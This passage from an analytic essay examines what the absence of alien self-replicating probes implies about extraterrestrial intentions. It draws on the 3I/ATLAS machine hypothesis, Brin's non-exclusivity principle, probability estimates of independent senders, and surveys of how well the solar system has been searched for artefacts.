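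If the makers are extinct, the promise can't bind them and they can't break it, so all that matters is what the machines will do. A probe could perhaps make a more credible promise about itself than a person can, by letting us inspect its instructions and watch it lock them. This promise would cover that probe and any copies it made faithfully, but not a distantly related probe that had separated from its line 5,000 generations earlier and had never heard of us.

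### The case of 3I/ATLAS

In *Is the Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS Alien Technology?*, Hibberd, Crowl and Loeb (2025) set out how hostile intent might look in a real object. They wrote in July 2025, just after a survey telescope had discovered 3I/ATLAS, the third object that astronomers had seen passing through the solar system from interstellar space. They explored the idea that it was an intelligent machine whose intentions might be benign, malign or somewhere in between. They called the paper largely a pedagogical exercise, and wrote that 3I/ATLAS was by far most likely to be a natural object, probably a comet.

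They based their case that the object was a machine mostly on its path. Its orbit was tilted only 5 degrees from the plane of the Earth's orbit, and it would pass fairly close to Venus, Mars and Jupiter. They put the chance of three such approaches at about 0.005 per cent. It would also be behind the Sun, as seen from the Earth, when it was closest to the Sun on 29 October. A spacecraft can brake best at that point, so the object could change course without our seeing it. They calculated that the object, or a probe or weapon it released, could best reach the Earth between 21 November and 5 December 2025.

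The figure of 0.005 per cent overstates the coincidence, because Hibberd and colleagues got it by multiplying the chances for three planets that they already knew the object would approach. They also suggested reasons why it would not come close to the Earth or Mercury, such as a wish to stay hidden from us. If both passing near a planet and keeping away from it can be read as deliberate, almost any path can suggest a motive. They acknowledged that people tend to see patterns in random scatter, and that three interstellar objects make a very small sample.

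They did, however, make a testable prediction, and the dates passed without a visitor or an attack. Observations also weakened the case that the object was a machine. In July, nobody had yet detected gas coming from it. Without gas and dust to account for some of its brightness, it would have had to be about 20 kilometres across, which is improbably large for an interstellar asteroid. *When Should Science Act on an Interstellar Anomaly?* (2026) reports that later observations showed it was active like a comet, so its solid core could be much smaller. Its mix of isotopes was unusual but consistent with formation somewhere cold and distant.

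*Breakthrough Listen Observations of 3I/ATLAS with the Green Bank Telescope* (2025) reports a search for radio signals between 1 and 12 gigahertz. The search was for narrowband signals, which all human spacecraft use to communicate, and it found no credible ones from the object. A silent probe would have given the same result, so this is weaker evidence than the gas.

*When Should Science Act on an Interstellar Anomaly?* (2026) also notes that 3I/ATLAS received Level 4 on the Loeb Scale, a proposed ranking of how strange an interstellar object is. Level 4 means the anomalies deserve a documented plan for further tests, but it is not a probability that the object is artificial.

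How much an anomaly should persuade someone depends heavily on what they believed beforehand. Lane gives the example of a strange event that has a 5 per cent chance of occurring through a hoax or mistake, and a 50 per cent chance of occurring if extraterrestrials are here. After seeing it, someone who thought there was a 1 per cent chance that extraterrestrials were here should raise that to 9 per cent, while someone who began at 10 per cent should raise it to 53 per cent.

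Each further observation of 3I/ATLAS that fits a comet, including measurements of its isotopes, makes it less likely that the object was a probe in disguise, because a real comet would look like one anyway, while a probe would do so only if its makers had disguised it. Hibberd and colleagues mention such a disguise in Stanisław Lem's novel *Fiasco*, in which a human ship enters an inhabited system posing as a comet, with an artificial crust that gives off gas.

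## What the absence of probes shows about intentions

Nobody has found a confirmed alien probe in the solar system. Even if probes take few resources to build and a civilisation expands wherever its probes do, this absence has several possible explanations. Other civilisations may not want to expand, or they may not exist, as Tipler concluded. They may also have wanted to expand and been stopped by something, or their probes may be here and we have missed them.

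Frank Drake thought civilisations had better things to do than send out probes. In his 1982 letter to Physics Today, he objected to Tipler's "readiness to assume the possible to be the inevitable". A rich civilisation could build cities on its oceans, turn its polar regions into gardens, terraform nearby planets and put colonies in space. Drake guessed that extraterrestrials were living well in their own planetary systems, and that we would hear from them by radio if at all. He admitted that his argument was as inconclusive as Tipler's, because we know too little to theorise about alien societies.

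Tipler replied that the price would fall. He estimated that a probe flying at a tenth of the speed of light would cost 100 trillion dollars, but he expected raw materials to keep getting cheaper relative to wages, which would reduce the cost to 100 billion dollars in 400 years. An economy that filled a whole solar system might also have 10 to 100 times as many people to share the cost.

Even if Tipler was wrong about prices, Drake described only what a sensible civilisation would probably do. He may have been right about nearly every civilisation, but a single exception could fill the galaxy with probes.

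### Brin's principle of non-exclusivity

In *The Great Silence*, Brin (1983) considered why space-faring species "or their machine surrogates" do not seem to pervade the galaxy. In a passage that Ćirković quotes, he tentatively proposed that "diversity will tend to prevail unless there exists a mechanism to enforce conformity". Brin argued, for example, that even if civilisations tend to run out of resources before they can expand, at least a few would see the shortage coming and plan for it. Similarly, if most civilisations prefer to stay at home, a few probably don't.

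*Where Are They?* (Bostrom 2008) gives further reasons to doubt that every civilisation stays at home, and two of them also apply to postbiological civilisations. First, most resources are in space, and a civilisation could use them to build temples, supercomputers or whatever else it values. Second, a civilisation that doesn't want to expand now might change its mind in 50,000 years, which is too short a delay to matter.

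Ćirković defends Brin's principle of non-exclusivity by comparing two explanations of the silence. In one, every civilisation destroys itself with nuclear or biological weapons, so the same disaster has to happen separately on millions of planets. In the other, the galaxy's first civilisation quarantines all the later ones, so a single cause explains everything. He invented the quarantine as an illustration and doesn't claim it is likely. He argues that a simple cause that has to act millions of times isn't automatically better than a complicated one that acts once. He therefore treats non-exclusivity as separate from Occam's razor, which concerns only how simple an explanation is. He accepts that the principle might be false, but recommends it for sorting explanations.

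Self-destruction could have a common cause too, which makes the contrast less sharp. Bostrom suggests that there may be some technology that virtually every advanced civilisation discovers and that almost always leads to disaster. Civilisations that differed in every other way could then still meet the same end.

Diversity also doesn't guarantee that any particular thing happens. If Gerver was right that the chance of a species paying for a probe could be below one in ten billion, civilisations could vary a great deal without any of them launching one. To judge the claim that every civilisation refrains, we need some idea of how likely a launch is and how many opportunities there have been.

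### How many senders there are

Suppose that 100 civilisations have been able to launch self-copying probes, and that each had a 1 per cent chance of launching them at some point in its history. The chance that none of them did is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so it would not be surprising if they had all refrained.

But the sender may be only a group within a civilisation, such as an agency, a company or a sect. If each of the 100 civilisations contains ten groups that can launch independently, and each group has a 1 per cent chance of launching, the chance of no launch is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent. Each group is no more likely to launch than a civilisation was in the first calculation, but there are ten times as many groups, and a civilisation refrains only if all its groups do.

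We can also use the calculation to estimate how unlikely each sender must have been to launch. If we rule out any explanation that gives silence less than a 5 per cent chance, each of 100 independent senders could have had at most a 3 per cent chance of launching. With 1,000 senders, the limit is 0.3 per cent.

The number of groups able to launch a probe depends on the cost. Ivliev (2026) calculates in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* that a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light has 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy. At 50 dollars per megawatt-hour, that much electricity would cost about 625,000 dollars. A real launcher would waste much of its energy, and the probe might be far more expensive than the electricity. But if a machine that small could copy itself, a rich civilisation might contain thousands of groups that could afford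 to send one.

The 1 per cent also has to cover a civilisation's whole history. If a civilisation has a 1 per cent chance of launching probes in each 10,000 years and lasts for a million years, it has a 63 per cent chance of launching them at some point. Restraint that looks secure over a few centuries may therefore fail over a million years.

### A shared cause or an enforced ban

These figures assume that the senders decide independently, which is unlikely for groups on the same planet. They share laws and a culture, and a government might forbid them all to launch. A ban that prevented nine launches in ten would reduce each group's chance from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and the chance of no launch would return to 37 per cent. But each government would have to enforce its ban for as long as its civilisation lasted, because if the ban lapsed for a century, all ten groups could launch.

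A cause that affected every civilisation would make a much bigger difference. Suppose three explanations start out equally likely: nobody else exists, 100 civilisations exist and choose freely, or 100 civilisations exist and one cause stops them all. Suppose also that we would certainly have noticed the results of any launch. If each civilisation makes a single decision, the absence of probes lowers the probability of free choice from 33 per cent to about 15 per cent. If each contains ten independent groups, the probability falls to 0.002 per cent. But the absence can't help us choose between an empty galaxy and a shared cause, because we would see no probes in either case.

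Some shared causes would have nothing to do with motives. Self-copying spacecraft might be impossible to build, or civilisations might always die out before they can build them. Other causes would be reasons that everyone finds convincing, such as Sagan and Newman's fear of runaway copying. Ivliev discusses Sergey Popov's proposal that civilisations will delegate their largest decisions to artificial intelligence, which will reject expansion if prestige and romance are its main attractions. Ivliev replies that rationality depends on goals, and that a civilisation that wants to preserve its knowledge has good reason to send copies elsewhere. Popov's explanation therefore requires the machines to have similar goals everywhere, as well as similar intelligence.

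A ban enforced across the galaxy would show more about the enforcer's intentions than about anyone else's. In the zoo hypothesis, extraterrestrials deliberately leave the Earth alone and hide from us. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, thinks that the choice may be between "the zoo hypothesis or nothing", where "nothing" means that technological civilisations have been very rare. But he sees no reason why many civilisations would all follow the same rules, and calls the assumption that they would the "monocultural fallacy". This objection doesn't apply to Ćirković's scenario, in which a single civilisation enforces the quarantine, because the others don't have to agree.

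The enforcer would still need some way to stop intruders, probably machines stationed near the places it protected. Deadly probes would be another kind of enforcer, and a lecture summary of Brin's paper, *The 'Great Silence'*, supposes that one civilisation in 10,000 is paranoid enough to send them. In either case, the solar system might contain alien machines after all. We would see no one else because the machines' makers wished to control other civilisations, which might themselves have wanted very much to expand.

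### Launches that never reach us

Civilisations might also launch probes that don't survive. Peacock (2018), in *Fermi and Lotka*, bases this suggestion on a pattern that Alfred Lotka found in scientific publishing in 1926. The number of scientists with n papers falls roughly as 1/n², so a few people write a great many and most write very few. Peacock proposes that survival follows a similar law, with very few species surviving enough threats to become noticeable across the galaxy. He thinks probes would face the same odds, so we shouldn't necessarily expect to have seen any even if someone is making them. If he is right, we can infer very little from their absence about what their makers wanted.

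Peacock calls the law a working hypothesis and says its application to probes needs more study. The law's main weakness is that the share of surviving lines falls slowly compared with the growth of a doubling population. If that share fell as 1/n², one line in 900 would survive 30 generations. But if each probe made two copies, there would be more than a billion lines by then, of which about 1.2 million would survive. To stop the spread, the threats would have to destroy most of the probes at once, or weaken every line as Kowald's error catastrophe would.

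### Civilisations and probes that are hard to see

Other civilisations might be compact, like Ćirković's city-states, and use too little energy for us to notice them. Ivliev cites an infrared survey that looked for galaxies in which a civilisation had turned much of the starlight into waste heat. The survey found no obvious cases, but it couldn't have detected a civilisation that occupied a single planetary system. Being compact therefore helps to explain why we don't see the civilisations themselves. It doesn't explain the absence of their probes, since the city-states are supposed to send out scouts, and how easily we could see a scout doesn't depend on how much energy its civilisation uses at home.

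Ivliev argues that expansion itself would be quiet. Once machines can maintain and extend industry beyond the home planet with little help from living beings, a civilisation could send small probes that hibernate for long periods and signal only occasionally. The probes would copy themselves within strict limits and leave worlds with life alone. In his example, the civilisation launches one probe a year for 10,000 years, each to a different star within 100 light years. If each successful probe makes two or three more, there could be between a million and a billion sites within a few million years, and none would have to be visible from another star.

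He gives four possible reasons why we haven't found such machines: no old civilisation with this ability arose close enough, such civilisations spread very sparsely, their probes are too faint for us to detect, or social and ethical constraints stop everyone. He prefers the first, because it doesn't require many civilisations to coordinate or hide. He therefore thinks the absence of artefacts is informative whether expansion is loud or quiet.

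That seems too strong, because the quieter the expansion is, the less we learn from not seeing it. Suppose we start with a 50 per cent probability that quiet probes are here, and our searches had a 1 per cent chance of finding them if they were. Finding nothing would lower that probability only to 49.7 per cent.

Ivliev's argument that some civilisations would launch also depends on what the probes are to their makers. He writes that a civilisation should send backups if pV > c, where p is the chance per billion years of a disaster that would destroy a civilisation confined to one place, V is the value the civilisation puts on its own survival and heritage, and c is the cost of the backups. He thinks c is so small that almost any civilisation with a future to protect would meet this condition. But the formula leaves out the harm that runaway probes could do, and it works only if the backups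 keep preserving what their makers value.

### How thoroughly anyone has looked

Crawford points out that a lack of evidence counts as evidence of absence only after a sufficient search. We have the best evidence about the Earth. If extraterrestrials had ever taken it over for their own purposes, he argues, we would not be here with our evolutionary history intact. Our being here is therefore evidence against long-term settlers and machines that consume everything they reach, but much weaker evidence against a few small probes.

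For other worlds, the evidence depends on how detailed the images are. *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures* (2018) says that spacecraft have ruled out cities and other kilometre-scale technology on the surfaces of the Moon and Mars. *Opportunities for Technosignature Science in the Planetary Science and Astrobiology Decadal Survey* (2022) proposes ruling out any structure larger than 10 metres on every solid surface in the solar system.

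We are far from having searched the solar system closely enough to rule out probes. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) gives the resolution of existing maps as about 250 metres for Mercury, 1 kilometre for Venus, 3 kilometres for Saturn's moons and 10 kilometres for those of Uranus. Mars is mapped to 100 metres, with 1-metre images of about 1 per cent of its surface. The best lunar images have a resolution of half a metre, but Tomaswick (2026), in *Are Alien Probes Hiding in Our Backyard?*, reports that they cover only a small fraction of the Moon.

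Even large mines might escape notice. The pit around Freitas's factory would be about 40 kilometres across, or 13 pixels at a resolution of 3 kilometres. But it would be only 20 metres deep, and later impacts could blur its outline.

Tomaswick describes a paper in which the astronomer Joseph Lazio concludes that we can't yet rule out the presence of at least one alien artefact in the solar system today. Drifting objects are hard to identify even when we see them. In 2020, astronomers found what they took for an asteroid on an odd orbit, and its infrared spectrum later showed that it was a rocket stage from NASA's 1966 Surveyor 2 mission. On Mars, dust storms, radiation and tiny meteorites could wear away an inactive artefact within a few million years.

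Telescope searches for probes near the Earth in the early 1980s found nothing, according to *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System* (2025). *The Search for Technosignatures* describes an older, disputed candidate, nine points of light on a photographic plate that Palomar Observatory took in April 1950, before anyone had launched a satellite. They don't appear on plates taken half an hour earlier and six days later. Villarroel and colleagues suggested that such flashes might come from reflective objects in orbit, partly because the flashes seemed to be rarer in the Earth's shadow. Other researchers think that flaws in the emulsion could explain them, and a 2026 study by Watters and colleagues disputes the evidence from the shadow.

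Henrique, Sheikh and Fields (2026), in *Solar System Surface Technosignatures*, report that nobody has found an artefact, or even a candidate, on another world's surface, and that nobody has yet calculated numerical limits on how common such artefacts could be. The Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has taken more than two million detailed images of the Moon, and researchers have begun to search them with machine learning. One program picked out the Apollo 17 lander without being trained on examples of what to look for. Henrique and colleagues also want to train programs on satellite images of ancient structures on Earth, though such programs might miss anything that didn't resemble human work.

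A search for debris could also help distinguish an empty galaxy from one full of civilisations that don't launch probes. Crawford describes Alexey Arkhipov's idea that any space-faring civilisation will produce debris, and that starlight will push the smallest specks out between the stars. Some would end up in lunar soil, even if the civilisation never left its own planetary system and was trying to hide. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) proposes that searching a cubic metre of that soil could begin to set limits on how many civilisations have existed. If researchers found specks from many civilisations and a thorough search still found no probes, we would have much better evidence that civilisations can exist without sending any.

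### What the absence implies under each view

Zuckerman (2026), in *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence*, infers from the lack of probes that no alien civilisation has come within about 100 light years of the Earth in the past few billion years. This follows only if a civilisation that close would have sent a probe and we would have found it. The inference assumes that such a civilisation would have a motive to send a probe, so it can't also be evidence for that motive.

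If a civilisation's probes are an extension of it, the lack of large machinery in the parts of the solar system we have examined well means that no civilisation has expanded into them. If we learned that many civilisations were able to launch probes, we could conclude that nearly all the groups within them were unwilling to do so or that something stopped them. The absence of probes still wouldn't show that they had no wish to expand, because a ban or an early extinction would also explain it.

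If probes stop being part of the civilisation that built them, a civilisation could decide not to launch any and still want to expand. If it wanted to fill the galaxy with its own people, it would have a strong reason not to let self-copying machines get there first. To learn about its ambitions, we would have to consider the absence of settlers instead. We also couldn't be sure that nobody had launched probes, since they might have set out and later chosen to stop.

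If sending probes and expanding are different projects, the Earth's undisturbed history is evidence that nobody occupied it, but little evidence that nobody was curious about it. A civilisation with no interest in territory could have sent a probe to every large moon in the solar system. We could have missed one the size of Voyager on a moon of Saturn, because a single pixel in our maps of those moons can cover several square kilometres.
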